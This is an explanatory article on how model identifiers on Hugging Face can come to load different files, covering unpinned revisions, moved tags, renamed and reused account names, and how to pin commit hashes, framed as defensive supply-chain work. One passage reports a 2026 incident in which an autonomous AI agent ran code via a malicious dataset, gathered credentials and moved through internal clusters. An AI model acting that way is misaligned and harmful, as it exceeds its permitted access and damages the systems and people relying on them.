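# Mutable Model Repositories and Renamed Model Identifiers as an Integrity Risk

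## How a model name leads to files on a machine

A model hub is a website that stores and distributes machine-learning models, much as a package registry distributes software libraries. Hugging Face runs the largest one. Developers rarely download model files by hand. Instead, they write the model's name in their code, and a library fetches whatever files the hub currently holds under that name. This name, called a model identifier, usually has the form owner/model-name, where the owner part is a namespace belonging to a user or organisation account. The files behind an identifier can change. The owner can overwrite or move them, and sometimes a stranger can take over the name. Security engineers would class this as an integrity risk because the files that run may differ from the files that somebody chose, tested and approved.

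In this invented example, a team at an insurance company picks an open-weight model, meaning one whose learned numbers anyone can download, to draft replies to customers. The model is named `example-lab/heron-8b`. In March the team spends three weeks testing it on old letters and trying to make it reveal personal data, then writes a report approving `example-lab/heron-8b` for use. In June a colleague sets up the production server, copies the loading code from the test machine and runs it. Although the code is identical, it may load a different model, depending on how the name is turned into files on the server's disk.

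### What a repository holds

Each identifier on Hugging Face leads to a repository, a versioned folder containing one model's files. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* describes the hub as a collection of Git repositories. Git is the system most programmers use to record successive states of their source code, and each recorded state is called a commit.

The weights, which are the model's learned numbers, take up nearly all the space, but they can't be used alone. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also counts the architecture, vocabulary files and configuration settings as parts of the package, all essential for correct use. Editing any of these can change what the model does even if the weights stay identical. The configuration fixes the shape of the network, and a companion file often sets defaults for generation, such as how random the choice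 of each word is. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. If the numbering changes, the model receives a different input for the same sentence.

Models built for conversation usually also come with a chat template, a short piece of code that joins the messages into one string and marks who is speaking. A template can also insert a default instruction when the developer supplies none. Suppose the template for the team's model inserts an instruction not to give legal advice. Anyone who deletes that line changes the model's behaviour by editing a file of a few kilobytes that hardly anybody opens.

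Some repositories also include Python code that the user's machine runs when it loads the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) counted 36,697 such repositories among 2,107,935 models on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. Their code includes custom architectures, tokenizers and preprocessing, and the number of new repositories with such code jumped when prominent models came out. Some weight formats can also contain executable code.

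### From the name to the disk

Yasmin and colleagues give a typical example of loading code that makes two calls, one for the tokenizer and one for the model. Each call specifies only the name `bert-base-multilingual-cased`, not a version, so the library uses a default.

The version that code requests is called the revision. If the code doesn't specify one, the library downloads the latest version on `main`, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. `main` is the default branch. A branch is a named line of development, and its name always refers to its newest commit.

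The library then has to find the exact commit that `main` refers to. In Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from a version of the Python client before 1.0, the client first sends a request for each file that fetches no content. The server replies with a hash of the file, the file's size, and the hash of the commit that `main` refers to at that moment. A commit hash is a string of 40 hexadecimal characters that Git computes from a commit's contents and history.

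The client can use this reply to fill its cache, a folder on the local disk. Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp, three common programs for running models, all use the cache layout described in Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. After the team's first download in March, the file `refs/main` contains only the commit hash. A folder in `snapshots/`, named after that commit, contains links with the model files' ordinary names. The links point to the files' contents in `blobs/`, where each file is named by its own hash, so a weight file common to two versions is stored only once. The loading library reads the files through the snapshot folder, builds the network from the configuration and fills in the weights.

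Weight files run to many gigabytes, and a full Git clone downloads every past version of every file. The repository on the server therefore holds only a small pointer file for each one, while the data sits in remote storage, according to Hugging Face's *Xet*. The pointer contains the real file's size and SHA-256 digest, as Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* describes. The digest is a string of 64 hexadecimal characters that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The storage system, Xet, splits each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, packs new chunks into larger blocks and, per Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, stores each block once under its own hash. An altered file therefore gets a new address and leaves the old one in place.

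The commit hash depends on the pointer file, which contains the digest of the weights. The 40-character hash therefore fixes the contents of both the small text files and the large binary files.

Loading a model takes several downloads, and `main` can move between them. A developer raised this in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*. According to an April 2026 reply that traces the code, apparently not written by Hugging Face staff, Transformers fetches the configuration first to learn the commit hash, but uses that hash mainly to look up files already in the cache. If a file is missing from the cache, Transformers requests it using the original revision. A download could therefore in principle combine the configuration of one version with the weights of the next. `snapshot_download`, which fetches a whole repository, avoids this by resolving the name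 once and using the same commit for every file. `main` would have to move in the short time between requests to cause a mix-up, and nobody in the thread reports one.

In June the production server starts with an empty cache, so the client looks up `main` and downloads the files it currently points to. The old test machine would be no safer. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that if a file has changed and the code requests the latest version, the client downloads the new file and keeps the previous one. The client skips the network check only when the code gives a full commit hash and the file is already on disk. The March version is probably still on the test machine, in a folder named with the March commit hash, but nobody on the team wrote that hash down.

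The cache can also hide a change. When the client cannot find the repository because the owner has deleted it or made it private, the pre-1.0 code looks for the last cached copy and returns it without an error. The test machine could keep loading the March files for months after the original disappeared from the hub. The new server, running the same code, would fail, or download a stranger's files if somebody else had taken the name.

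### References that move and references that stay

A tag is a name a maintainer gives to one commit, usually to mark a release such as `v1.0`. Branches, tags, commit hashes and digests all identify a version, but they differ in whether they can later lead to different bytes.

| Reference | What it looks like | Can it later lead to different bytes? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier alone | `example-lab/heron-8b` | Yes. It means the newest commit on `main` |
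| Branch | `main` | Yes, with every new commit |
| Tag | `v1.0` | Yes, if someone with write access moves or recreates it |
| Commit hash | 40 hexadecimal characters | No, though the commit can become unavailable |
| SHA-256 digest | 64 hexadecimal characters | No. It identifies one file's contents, wherever the file is |

The tag is the entry most likely to surprise people, since developers tend to treat a release label as permanent. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared successive archived snapshots of public code repositories and found 10.2 million tag alterations in about 189,000 repositories. Most were deletions. Around 626,000 were moves, in which a tag was pointed at something else, and the files differed in 68% of those. The study covered source-code repositories, not model hubs, and only 0.41% of the repositories with a tag and at least two snapshots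 had an altered tag, so moved tags are uncommon. But Git does not prevent them, and on Hugging Face anyone with write permission can delete a tag and create it again.

The "no" for commit hashes has two qualifications. The hash must be complete, because Hugging Face does not accept the seven-character abbreviations that programmers often use. Git's 40-character hashes also come from SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have constructed collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same output. Constructing a collision takes deliberate effort, so this weakness is irrelevant to accidental changes.

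Different commit hashes also don't prove that the files differ. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* notes that when a user duplicates a model on the hub, the copy's history collapses into a single commit. The copy can then hold the same files, with the same digests, under a new commit hash. Matching commit hashes are good evidence of matching contents, but when the hashes differ, someone has to compare the digests to learn whether the contents differ too.

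### Four ways the same name yields different files

The most likely change between March and June is an ordinary update rather than an attack. Anyone with write permission on `example-lab/heron-8b` can add a commit to `main`. In an organisation, that may be many people, and their reasons are mostly innocent, such as retrained weights or a corrected tokenizer. The team probably wouldn't notice the change from the model's name or documentation. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared neither in the version given in the model's name nor in its documentation. It also notes that Hugging Face has no official versioning mechanism for models. The repository's commit history lists recent changes, but the loading code doesn't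 print them.

Owners can also rename a repository or transfer it to another account. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, this requires write or admin rights in the organisations involved, and users cannot transfer a repository directly to each other, although they can do so through an organisation. After a rename, the hub redirects requests from the old identifier to the new one. The Python client follows the redirect without a warning and caches the download under the old name, so a user is very unlikely to notice. The change does not itself alter the repository's contents, but if the repository moved to a different organisation, different people can now overwrite it.

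Redirects are also not fully dependable. In the longest answer in *How to change your username*, a 2026 forum thread, a user who had searched the documentation reported that Hugging Face describes redirects for a single renamed repository but gives no equivalent guarantee for a renamed organisation. The same answer recalls a case from 2022 in which an old identifier worked in a browser and in `git clone` but failed in Transformers. Developers merged a fix for a related redirect fault in the hub's Python client that August. Users can at least see that kind of failure, but a redirect can also give way to a new repository at the old name. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, the user patrickramos had renamed a repository, deleted it and created another under the original name, and complained that the link still led to the old one. Hugging Face attributed this to the browser's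 cache and announced a change to fix it, so the new repository was meant to take precedence. *Renaming a repository*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, explicitly warns owners that reusing the old name ends the redirect.

The third possibility is that the name passes to someone else, unlike in the forum case, where one person held it throughout. An owner gives up an account, the hub lets someone else register its name, and the new holder creates a repository with the same model name. Security researchers have demonstrated such takeovers. On a fresh machine the user would see an ordinary download, because the identifier includes the account's name but nothing that distinguishes one holder from the next. If the user requested the March commit hash, however, the client would raise an error because the hub would have no such commit, unless the new holder had uploaded the original history and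 with it the original files.

Finally, an intruder who steals an access token with write permission can push a commit with the owner's rights. Users would see the same owner and name, and what looks like a routine update. An intruder inside the hub could do more, because the server supplies both the files and the hashes that the client records. In a plain web download, the pre-1.0 client compares only the file's size with the announced size, then names the cached file after the hash the server reported.

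According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines in July 2026, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later described the intrusion as an accidental attack by OpenAI. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its published software packages were clean. But it published this finding in the week it detected the intrusion, while part of its assessment was still under way. An outside user could have checked a given model independently only by comparing its files with digests recorded before the break-in.

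## Checking who controls a model name

The insurance team approved a model by name, so the first thing to check is whether the account called `example-lab` still belongs to the people who trained `heron-8b`. Hugging Face does not let two accounts hold the same name at once, but Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone can register a name after the user or organisation that held it deletes its account. The two researchers, who work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used names they had registered this way to run their own code inside Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

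### How a name changes hands

An owner who deletes a repository keeps control of its name, because creating a repository in that namespace requires write permission. Strangers can claim the name only if the owner gives up the account.

Suppose example-lab runs out of money and deletes its account. Requests for `example-lab/heron-8b` now return a 404 (not found) error. The team's new production server fails to start, and somebody investigates. The failure lasts until a stranger registers `example-lab` and creates a repository called `heron-8b`. The same code then works again, and a busy engineer may conclude that the hub had a temporary fault. Machines with a cached copy may not fail at all, which makes the outage a less dependable warning.

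Now suppose a larger company buys example-lab, transfers the models to its own account and closes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for `example-lab/heron-8b` to the new location, and Saraf and Balassiano found that the redirect continues after the old account is closed. But a new repository at the old name takes precedence, so a stranger who registers `example-lab` and creates `heron-8b` ends the redirect. The team's code will then have loaded `heron-8b` from its original owner, the buyer and a stranger without a failed request. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that this lack of downtime may make the takeover less likely to draw suspicion.

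In both cases, while the name is free, a request returns either a 404 error or a redirect to a different owner, and the old owner's page is missing. These signs disappear once someone takes over the name. A team that first checks after the takeover has nothing to compare the model page with unless it kept a record.

### Old names in catalogues and code

Saraf and Balassiano looked for abandoned names in four settings. They took over names in two of them, both cloud services. In the other two, they found only references to names that a stranger could have registered.

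Google's Vertex AI is a managed service for building and running machine-learning models. Its catalogue, Model Garden, includes Hugging Face models that customers can deploy. A green check mark beside a model's name means that Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano found several models that still had the check mark after their owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and created a model with the same name as the original. Their model contained code that opened a connection from the machine running it to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment hosting it.

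That environment was a dedicated container, an isolated compartment for one workload, with limited scope within Google's cloud. Saraf and Balassiano do not report reaching other customers or Google's own systems from there, but an intruder could presumably have read whatever the customer sent to the model. The two researchers removed the malicious code from the repository after the test.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose owner has disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. The scans should catch most abandoned names, but if somebody registers a name within a few hours of its release, the next scan may find an account with the right name and pass the model. Saraf and Balassiano don't say whether Google also checks that the account is the same one as before.

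Azure AI Foundry is Microsoft's platform for developing AI applications, and its catalogue also includes many models from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano again found several whose owner names were available, registered one, and uploaded a model containing similar code. Deploying it gave them the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service that applications use to reach the model. They describe this as an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. Any further access would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do. They removed this code too. They informed Microsoft, but describe no change at Azure comparable to Google's scans, and SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions new checks only at Google.

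A search of public code on GitHub found thousands of open-source repositories, including several well-known projects, that referred to Hugging Face models whose owners no longer existed. Some of the models had been deleted. Others had been transferred, and references to them still worked through a redirect, so maintainers had no reason to check them. In one popular project, such a name was the default model setting, so anyone who ran the program without choosing a model would request it.

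"Thousands of repositories" counts the places where the problem could occur. Saraf and Balassiano don't say how many distinct abandoned names are involved, and one formerly popular model could account for many of the references. A reference in a public repository also doesn't show that anybody still runs the code.

The last setting was other model registries, some of which take models from Hugging Face and offer them on their own sites. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, listed thousands of models from Hugging Face, and several had owner names that a stranger could register. A Kaggle user could therefore receive a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. This case is the least developed of the four because Saraf and Balassiano report the listings but no takeover through Kaggle. The risk depends largely on when a registry fetches the files. If it stored a copy while the original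 owner still held the name, a later takeover would not affect that copy until the registry next updated it.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated what an attacker could do with an abandoned Hugging Face name, but they report no criminal use of one. The same weakness on GitHub has led to real hijackings. The security company Checkmarx described attacks on three popular software packages. The attacker hijacked two of them by taking over an old account name. A security researcher later claimed responsibility and published the technique, but the packages were public and in use, so anyone who installed them at the time received files the original maintainers had not written.

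Criminals can also spread malware through a model hub by registering a new name that resembles a trusted one, which is easier than taking over the original. A look-alike name only catches people when they choose a model, whereas a takeover also reaches code written years earlier. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* described an organisation on Hugging Face called `facebook-llama`, which had no connection with Facebook's parent company. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) described an account called `Open-OSS`, whose repository copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word and installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The download count was probably inflated, which is a reason not to treat a high number as a sign of trustworthiness.

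### The warning of 2023

Hugging Face had known of the problem for about two years when Unit 42 published. The security startup Legit Security disclosed it in 2023 under the name AI Jacking. *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* describes how the company's researchers renamed their own account from `high-rep-account` to `new-high-rep-account` and confirmed that the hub redirected requests for the old name. They then found that a new account could take `high-rep-account`. Renaming an account therefore releases its old name, so an organisation can expose its users without deleting anything.

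Legit Security then registered `sberbank-ai`, the former name of an organisation called `ai-forever`. The organisation's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. The researchers found tens of other accounts in the same position and suspected that the true number was much higher, because their list of past names was incomplete.

Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, said in The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* that the test put hundreds of thousands of developers' applications at risk. The published figures do not support that number. One application can download a model many times, such as each time it starts on a new server, and some of the 250,000 downloads may have used the new name. The test did show that a stranger could obtain the former name of a widely used publisher.

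Legit Security advised Hugging Face to retire old names, as GitHub does. Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular names. According to The Information, this mechanism automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets after a rename, and staff had to retire any others by hand. The mechanism had not retired `sberbank-ai`, and Hugging Face added that name to its blocklist manually after the report. Legit Security writes that Hugging Face did not answer further questions about whether it had changed the mechanism.

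Later evidence suggests that Hugging Face still normally releases deleted names. Saraf and Balassiano could still register them for their tests, and *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study of applications hosted on model hubs, also says that Hugging Face allows deleted account names to be reused. The user in *How to change your username* who found no promise of redirects for renamed organisations also found no published period for keeping their old names. The answer lists internal retention of deleted names as a possible reason for the hub to reject a requested name. Hugging Face probably holds back some popular names and releases the rest, but someone outside the company can't tell in advance whether it would release `example-lab`.

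### Retiring names or releasing them

GitHub has faced the same choice for longer. Its *Repository redirects are here* (2013) announced automatic redirects for renamed or transferred repositories and renamed accounts. Five years later, the maintainer of go-bindata, a popular tool for Go programmers, deleted the GitHub account that held it. A developer named Donat, who wrote about the case on the Donat Studios site, warned in The Register's *You can resurrect any deleted GitHub account name* (2018) that reviving an abandoned name and using it to distribute malware would not be difficult.

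That April, GitHub began to retire the name of any open-source project with more than 100 Git clones in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. Donat called this a "decent half step". Donat thought a complete solution would permanently retire the name of every deleted account or give each repository a permanent link that led to that repository for as long as it existed.

The current rule for renamed accounts, in GitHub's *Username reference*, keeps the threshold of 100 clones. It also covers projects used more than 100 times in the same week through GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, and accounts with a public repository containing an action listed on GitHub's marketplace. GitHub retires the combination of owner and repository name. Under such a rule, a stranger could still register `example-lab`, but the site would block them from creating a repository called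 `heron-8b` there.

The protection has failed several times. Checkmarx found a flaw, which GitHub then fixed, that would have let attackers take over more than 4,000 software packages despite the rule. Hundreds of those packages had over 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. According to Computer Weekly, it was the fourth such flaw in about two years, and three of the four dated from 2022. Each fix restored the protection, but a user who relied on retirement alone would have been exposed before it.

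There are good reasons to let names be reused. People choose names badly and want to start again, and in the forum thread *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, Hugging Face staff delete accounts on request so that they can. One of these users then found that an organisation had also been deleted, lost access to a Persian language model, and uploaded the model again. If deletion had also retired every name permanently, this ordinary mistake would have been harder to repair. Companies also need names that another account holds. The user MaxwellMeyer had renamed a personal account to `PramaLLC` and later wanted that name for the company's organisation account, but had already used the one rename the site allowed. A staff member freed the name manually.

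Reserving the names of deleted accounts without limit would also help squatters, who could register attractive names and then delete the accounts, leaving the names unusable for everyone. GitHub prohibits keeping inactive accounts to hold names for future use, and may remove or rename those accounts.

The argument for reserving names is that references to an account remain in use after the account is gone. When example-lab closes, nobody can list every script, notebook and product that contains its name, and whoever registers the name next receives their requests. A popularity threshold protects the names with the most users, which is sensible if a hub can review only a few. It does little for a specialised model that one hospital and one insurance company depend on. GitHub's threshold also counts only the week before the rename, so a project that nobody copied that week falls below it, even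 if many people installed it last year.

Retiring every combination of owner and model name, without a threshold, looks like the better compromise. The legitimate requests above mostly concern account names. MaxwellMeyer's company needed `PramaLLC` but didn't need to recreate a stranger's old repository under it. A former owner who deleted a model by accident would need an exception, which staff could grant after checking who was asking. GitHub already retires names reversibly for companies that use its enterprise service. The first time somebody in the company uses a public automation component, GitHub retires the component's name within that company, however unpopular the component is elsewhere. The company can make the name available again.

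Under this compromise, a stranger who registered `example-lab` could not publish `heron-8b` but could publish `heron-9b`, which many people would take for its successor. For account names with established reputations, a hub would have to reserve the whole name or show visitors that the holder had changed. Gu and colleagues recommend restricting the reuse of high-impact names through a policy similar to GitHub's.

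Gu and colleagues also found that reusing a name can put its new holder at risk. On Hugging Face, an access token for a hosted application remained valid for up to 24 hours, even if the owner deleted both the application and the account. If another organisation registered the account name within that time and created an application with the same name, the earlier holder could use the old token to open it, even if it was private. They reported this to Hugging Face.

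Publishers can protect their old names without waiting for a hub to change its rules. After a transfer or merger, the buyer can keep the old account open, and after a rename, the organisation can register its former name. On GitHub, an empty account kept for this purpose might violate the ban on inactive names, even though it protects existing users. The insurance team can take reassurance from an old account only as long as its owner remembers why it was kept.

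### Two identifiers with one web address

Reusing a name normally requires the exact old account name. Gu and colleagues found an exception in Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts so that people can try a model in a web browser. A Space has an owner/name identifier, as a model does, and its own web address, which Hugging Face forms by replacing the slash in the identifier with a hyphen. Account names can also contain hyphens, so the invented identifiers `example/lab-demo` and `example-lab/demo` would both give `example-lab-demo`.

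While both applications exist, Hugging Face adds a random suffix to the address of the newer one. But if the owner of the first application deletes it before anyone creates the second, Hugging Face detects no conflict and gives the second application the plain address that the first one had. Many websites display a Space in an iframe, a window in a web page that shows content from another address. A site that embedded the first application would then show its visitors the stranger's application instead, even though the site's owner had changed nothing and the address still belonged to Hugging Face.

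Gu and colleagues examined 938,602 public Spaces. About 47% had a hyphen in the identifier, and for nearly all of these, at least one account name that could produce a collision was unregistered. An attacker also needs the original Space to disappear and another website to keep displaying its address. Deletions were common, with 5,069 in the 30 days from 16 April 2025. Using a search engine for web page code, the researchers found 152 websites displaying 172 Spaces. Nine of those websites displayed a deleted Space whose address a stranger could claim.

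Nine affected sites is a small number, but Gu and colleagues regard it as a lower bound because search engines index such code poorly. They tested vulnerabilities only on their own accounts and applications, and contacted eight of the nine sites. Hugging Face fixed several of the problems they reported and paid them $2,369 in rewards, but they do not say whether the address collision was among those fixed.

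This fault does not affect model downloads, because a model identifier keeps the slash between owner and model name. But a company could reproduce the fault in its own systems. If the insurance company's internal mirror named its model folders by joining owner and model name with a hyphen, two publishers' models could end up in the same folder. Keeping the owner and the model name in separate fields avoids this.

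### A checklist for one name

The insurance team can run these checks on any model name it uses or plans to use, before approving the model and again whenever it sets up a new server.

1. Look at the owner's history. The account should exist, and its other models should be ones the publisher is known for. The repository's commits should go back to about the time the model came out. If the team tested the model in March and the oldest commit is from May, somebody has recreated the repository or replaced its history. An old first commit proves less, because whoever makes a Git commit can set its date. Hugging Face preserves downloads and likes when an owner renames or transfers a repository, so a well-known model with hardly any deserves a second look. The recreated model in Saraf and Balassiano's Vertex AI test had no likes. High counts, again, prove little.

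2. Follow any redirect. Request the identifier exactly as it appears in the code and compare the owner in the reply with the owner in the request. If they differ, check whether the old account still exists. If it is gone, a stranger may be able to take the name at any time, and the team should replace the old identifier as soon as it has confirmed the new one with the publisher. Legit Security recommends replacing redirected names in every case, which also covers an old account that its owner might delete next year. A request that succeeds without a redirect is normal for an untouched model and equally normal after a takeover, so the result is most useful beside one that the team recorded earlier.

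3. Trace catalogue entries to their origin. For a model from Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, Kaggle or an internal registry, find the Hugging Face identifier behind the entry and run the same checks on it. Ask the operator whether the catalogue keeps its own copy or fetches the files at each deployment, and which commit it uses. A mark showing that a model runs on the platform is no evidence about who now owns the name.

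4. Find the publisher's own statement of its current account name. It should come from somewhere the publisher controls outside the hub, such as its website or a release announcement, because the holder of a name on the hub writes the model's description there. The statement also has to be recent. Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in documentation and example notebooks, where they had presumably been correct once. The same account name on GitHub is weak support. Among 8,462 organisations with a Space on Hugging Face, Gu and colleagues found that about half had a name that also existed as an organisation on GitHub, and they did not establish that the same people held both. If there is no clear statement, write to the publisher. Keep the answer with its date, the identifier and the full commit hash of the version under test, so that the code can request exactly that version.

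## Finding model references in code and pinning their versions

Once the insurance team knows who holds `example-lab`, it can write the version it tested into its code. First it has to find every place its software requests `heron-8b`, because a single request without a version can bring in files other than the ones it tested. Ordinary software libraries are easier to find because a Python project usually lists them in one file, such as `requirements.txt`, which the installer reads. Yasmin and colleagues point out that models have no widely adopted equivalent, so their names end up wherever developers found convenient.

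### Where references hide

A text search for `example-lab/heron-8b` is a sensible start. It might find the loading call on the production server, the same call in a notebook left over from the March tests, and some old comments. The comments are harmless, and such false matches are common. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, inspected 383 files that a text search had flagged as loading a model. In 73 of them (19%) the match was wrong, for example because the code was inside a comment or the function came from an unrelated package.

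References that the search misses are a bigger problem. *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (Koohjani and Costa, 2025) distinguishes names fixed in the code from names that a program reads when it runs, for example from a configuration file. In the second case, the code might contain only `config["model_name"]`, while the name is in a settings file that another department maintains. A name can also be a default argument, the value a function uses when the caller supplies none. Developers who rely on the default never type the model's name and may not know which model they are using. Saraf and Balassiano found an abandoned name used as a default argument in a popular project.

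Even when a model's name is written in the code, it may not appear in the call that loads the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced model names through 1,156 Python files from 817 GitHub repositories. Developers often put the name directly in the loading call, but about as often they stored it in a variable first. In a few programs, a function written for the project downloaded the model and passed on only its local path, so the final loading call contained no model name.

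Some references are outside the team's code. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger base model, and publishers usually keep the two in separate repositories. One program that Nguyen and colleagues examined names both. Other programs name only the adapter, and the loading library reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration file. If the team had trained an adapter for `heron-8b` on its own letters, the production code might name only the adapter, but every new server would still download the base model from `example-lab`.

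An `auto_map` entry in a model's configuration can also direct the library to Python code in another repository. The user then requests one repository and receives files from two, which may have different owners.

Containers can also hide a reference. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. If the build process downloads the model, the image contains whatever version the hub served that day, and the running program makes no request for anyone to notice. If the image contains only the code, each new container may download the model again. Nguyen and colleagues counted 185 software packages, mostly container images, that came from repositories referring to models flagged as unsafe.

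Reading code misses some of these cases, so the team should also run the program and see what it downloads. The team can start with an empty cache, try each feature, and then list the repositories and commit hashes that appear in the cache. This test will miss models that the program loads only in rare circumstances, such as a backup for when the main model fails, and files that the program fetches without Hugging Face's client. A search of the code may find those.

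The inventory should record where each reference is, which version it specifies and who is responsible for it. It should also record whether loading the model runs code from the repository, since that code may need to be pinned separately.

### How rarely projects specify a version

Most teams would probably start such an inventory almost from nothing, judging by public code. Yasmin and colleagues studied 401 open-source projects that used pretrained models for a core function. The sample came from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars that loaded models from Hugging Face or from PyTorch Hub, a smaller hub. In 236 of the projects (58.9%), the models' names appeared only in source code. Another 80 projects mentioned some of their models in documentation or configuration files, and 85 listed all of them there. Only 28 of the 208 projects with several models listed every model outside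 the code, compared with 57 of the 193 that used a single model.

Only 47 projects (12%) specified a version for any model, always in code. That figure overstates how many had pinned a model, because Yasmin and colleagues counted tags as well as commit hashes. Practice may have improved since the study, which used a catalogue of repositories from July 2023 and examined the code as it stood in February 2024.

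In a newer study of a different group of projects, Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for 16,977 model names that Protect AI's database of security scans had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%) in public code, with 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories. Not every occurrence is dangerous. The most frequent name, with 976 occurrences, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. But the next, a text classifier called `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, appears 594 times in 449 repositories, including well-established projects.

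In the patterns of code around these names, Nguyen and colleagues found no step that verified a model's origin or compared a hash before loading. Any conditions that controlled loading dealt with practical matters, such as whether the machine already had a copy. Their software extracted at most the 50 most frequent patterns for each programming framework, so it could have missed checks that only a few projects use. It also excluded test files and could not detect checks that companies run outside their code. The result is good evidence that such checks are rare in public projects, but some developers may still make them.

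An inventory also needs regular updates, because projects accumulate models. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 active GitHub projects. Developers had changed a model reference in 14.4% of the pairs and a library in 38.1%. Part of this gap comes from version updates, which made up 39% of the library changes but weren't counted for models. Almost nine in ten model changes were additions. Developers documented only 38% of all model changes and 17% of the removals. The team therefore can't rely on release notes to learn that a colleague has added a model, and it should expect to find old model names left in the code.

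### How much repositories change

Unpinned references matter more because publishers change their repositories after a release. Several studies have counted changes on Hugging Face and found large totals, but these are easy to misread.

Ajibode and colleagues counted 1,282,874 file changes in the repositories of the 52,227 language models they studied. Of these, 524,419 (40.87%) were changes to weight files. The paper's abstract describes 40.87% as the share of weight changes that model names and documentation fail to reflect, but this does not match the calculation in its results. It is better to compare the 524,419 weight file changes with the 3,471 models that had a version label, such as `v2`, in their names. This comparison is still rough, because labels apply to whole repositories while changes are counted per file. Publishers often split a large model's weights into several files,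 so one round of retraining can produce several changes.

Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of changes behind a new whole version number, such as `v2`, and those behind a smaller step, such as `v1.1`. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will behave much as before just because its version number changed by a small step.

Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, covered more models of more kinds. Their data include 380,000 models and over 2.5 million commits up to November 2023, or between six and seven commits per model on average. They counted 184,631 edits to `config.json`, the main configuration file, and 137,669 to `pytorch_model.bin`, a common weights file. These totals apparently include first uploads, because the most frequently edited file, `.gitattributes`, normally arrives with a repository's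 first commit, and its 381,570 edits come to almost exactly one per model. Many later edits probably date from training, when some developers upload each intermediate version. The counts therefore show that repositories commonly change after they are created, but not how often a model changes after other people start using it.

Individual commits in the same study give a better idea of what users of an unchanged name received:

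- The publisher of `tiiuae/falcon-40b`, a large language model, revised its configuration in a commit titled "Move to in-library checkpoint (for real this time)". The new entries included the number of layers.
- The publisher of `nitrosocke/mo-di-diffusion`, an image generator, added a setting to make the model compatible with a particular method of generating images.
- The publisher of `anon8231489123/vicuna-13b-GPTQ-4bit-128g`, a compressed chat model, uploaded another weight file under the title "Safetensor added. Use this."

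All of these look like honest maintenance, and the last title specifies which weights to load. Castaño and colleagues also observed that publishers often edit the weights together with the configuration or the tokenizer. A program that combines old weights with a new tokenizer may therefore use files that were not meant to work together.

When Ajibode and colleagues compared successive labelled versions of models, they found that changes to the configuration or the training libraries consistently came with a change in performance. Publishers often release labelled versions in separate repositories, so this is indirect evidence about edits made without changing a model's name. It still suggests that the insurance team should not dismiss a change just because it affects only the configuration.

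### Pinning one loading call

To pin a model, the team adds a fixed revision to the request. Its current code gives only the name:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("example-lab/heron-8b")
```

With the full hash of the March commit (invented here), the call becomes:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/heron-8b",
    revision="3f9c1e7ab2d45068c7e1f0a9d36b82e5417cfa60",
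)
```

The March hash should still be in the test machine's cache, as the name of a snapshot folder. If there are several snapshot folders, the team can compare their dates with the dates of its tests. If the team still can't tell which version it approved, the safe option is to choose one and test it again.

The separate call that loads the tokenizer needs the same revision. Otherwise, a June tokenizer could split text differently before passing it to the March weights. The chat template usually loads with the tokenizer, so it could change too.

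The `revision` setting also accepts a branch or a tag, but neither reliably pins a version. `revision="main"` only repeats the default, and a tag such as `v1.0` can move too. RedDotRocket's *Silent Injection* lists branches and tags as unsafe, along with missing revisions, because anyone who takes over the publisher's account can change what users download. Tags are also rare, and Castaño and colleagues found them on only about 550 of the 380,000 models.

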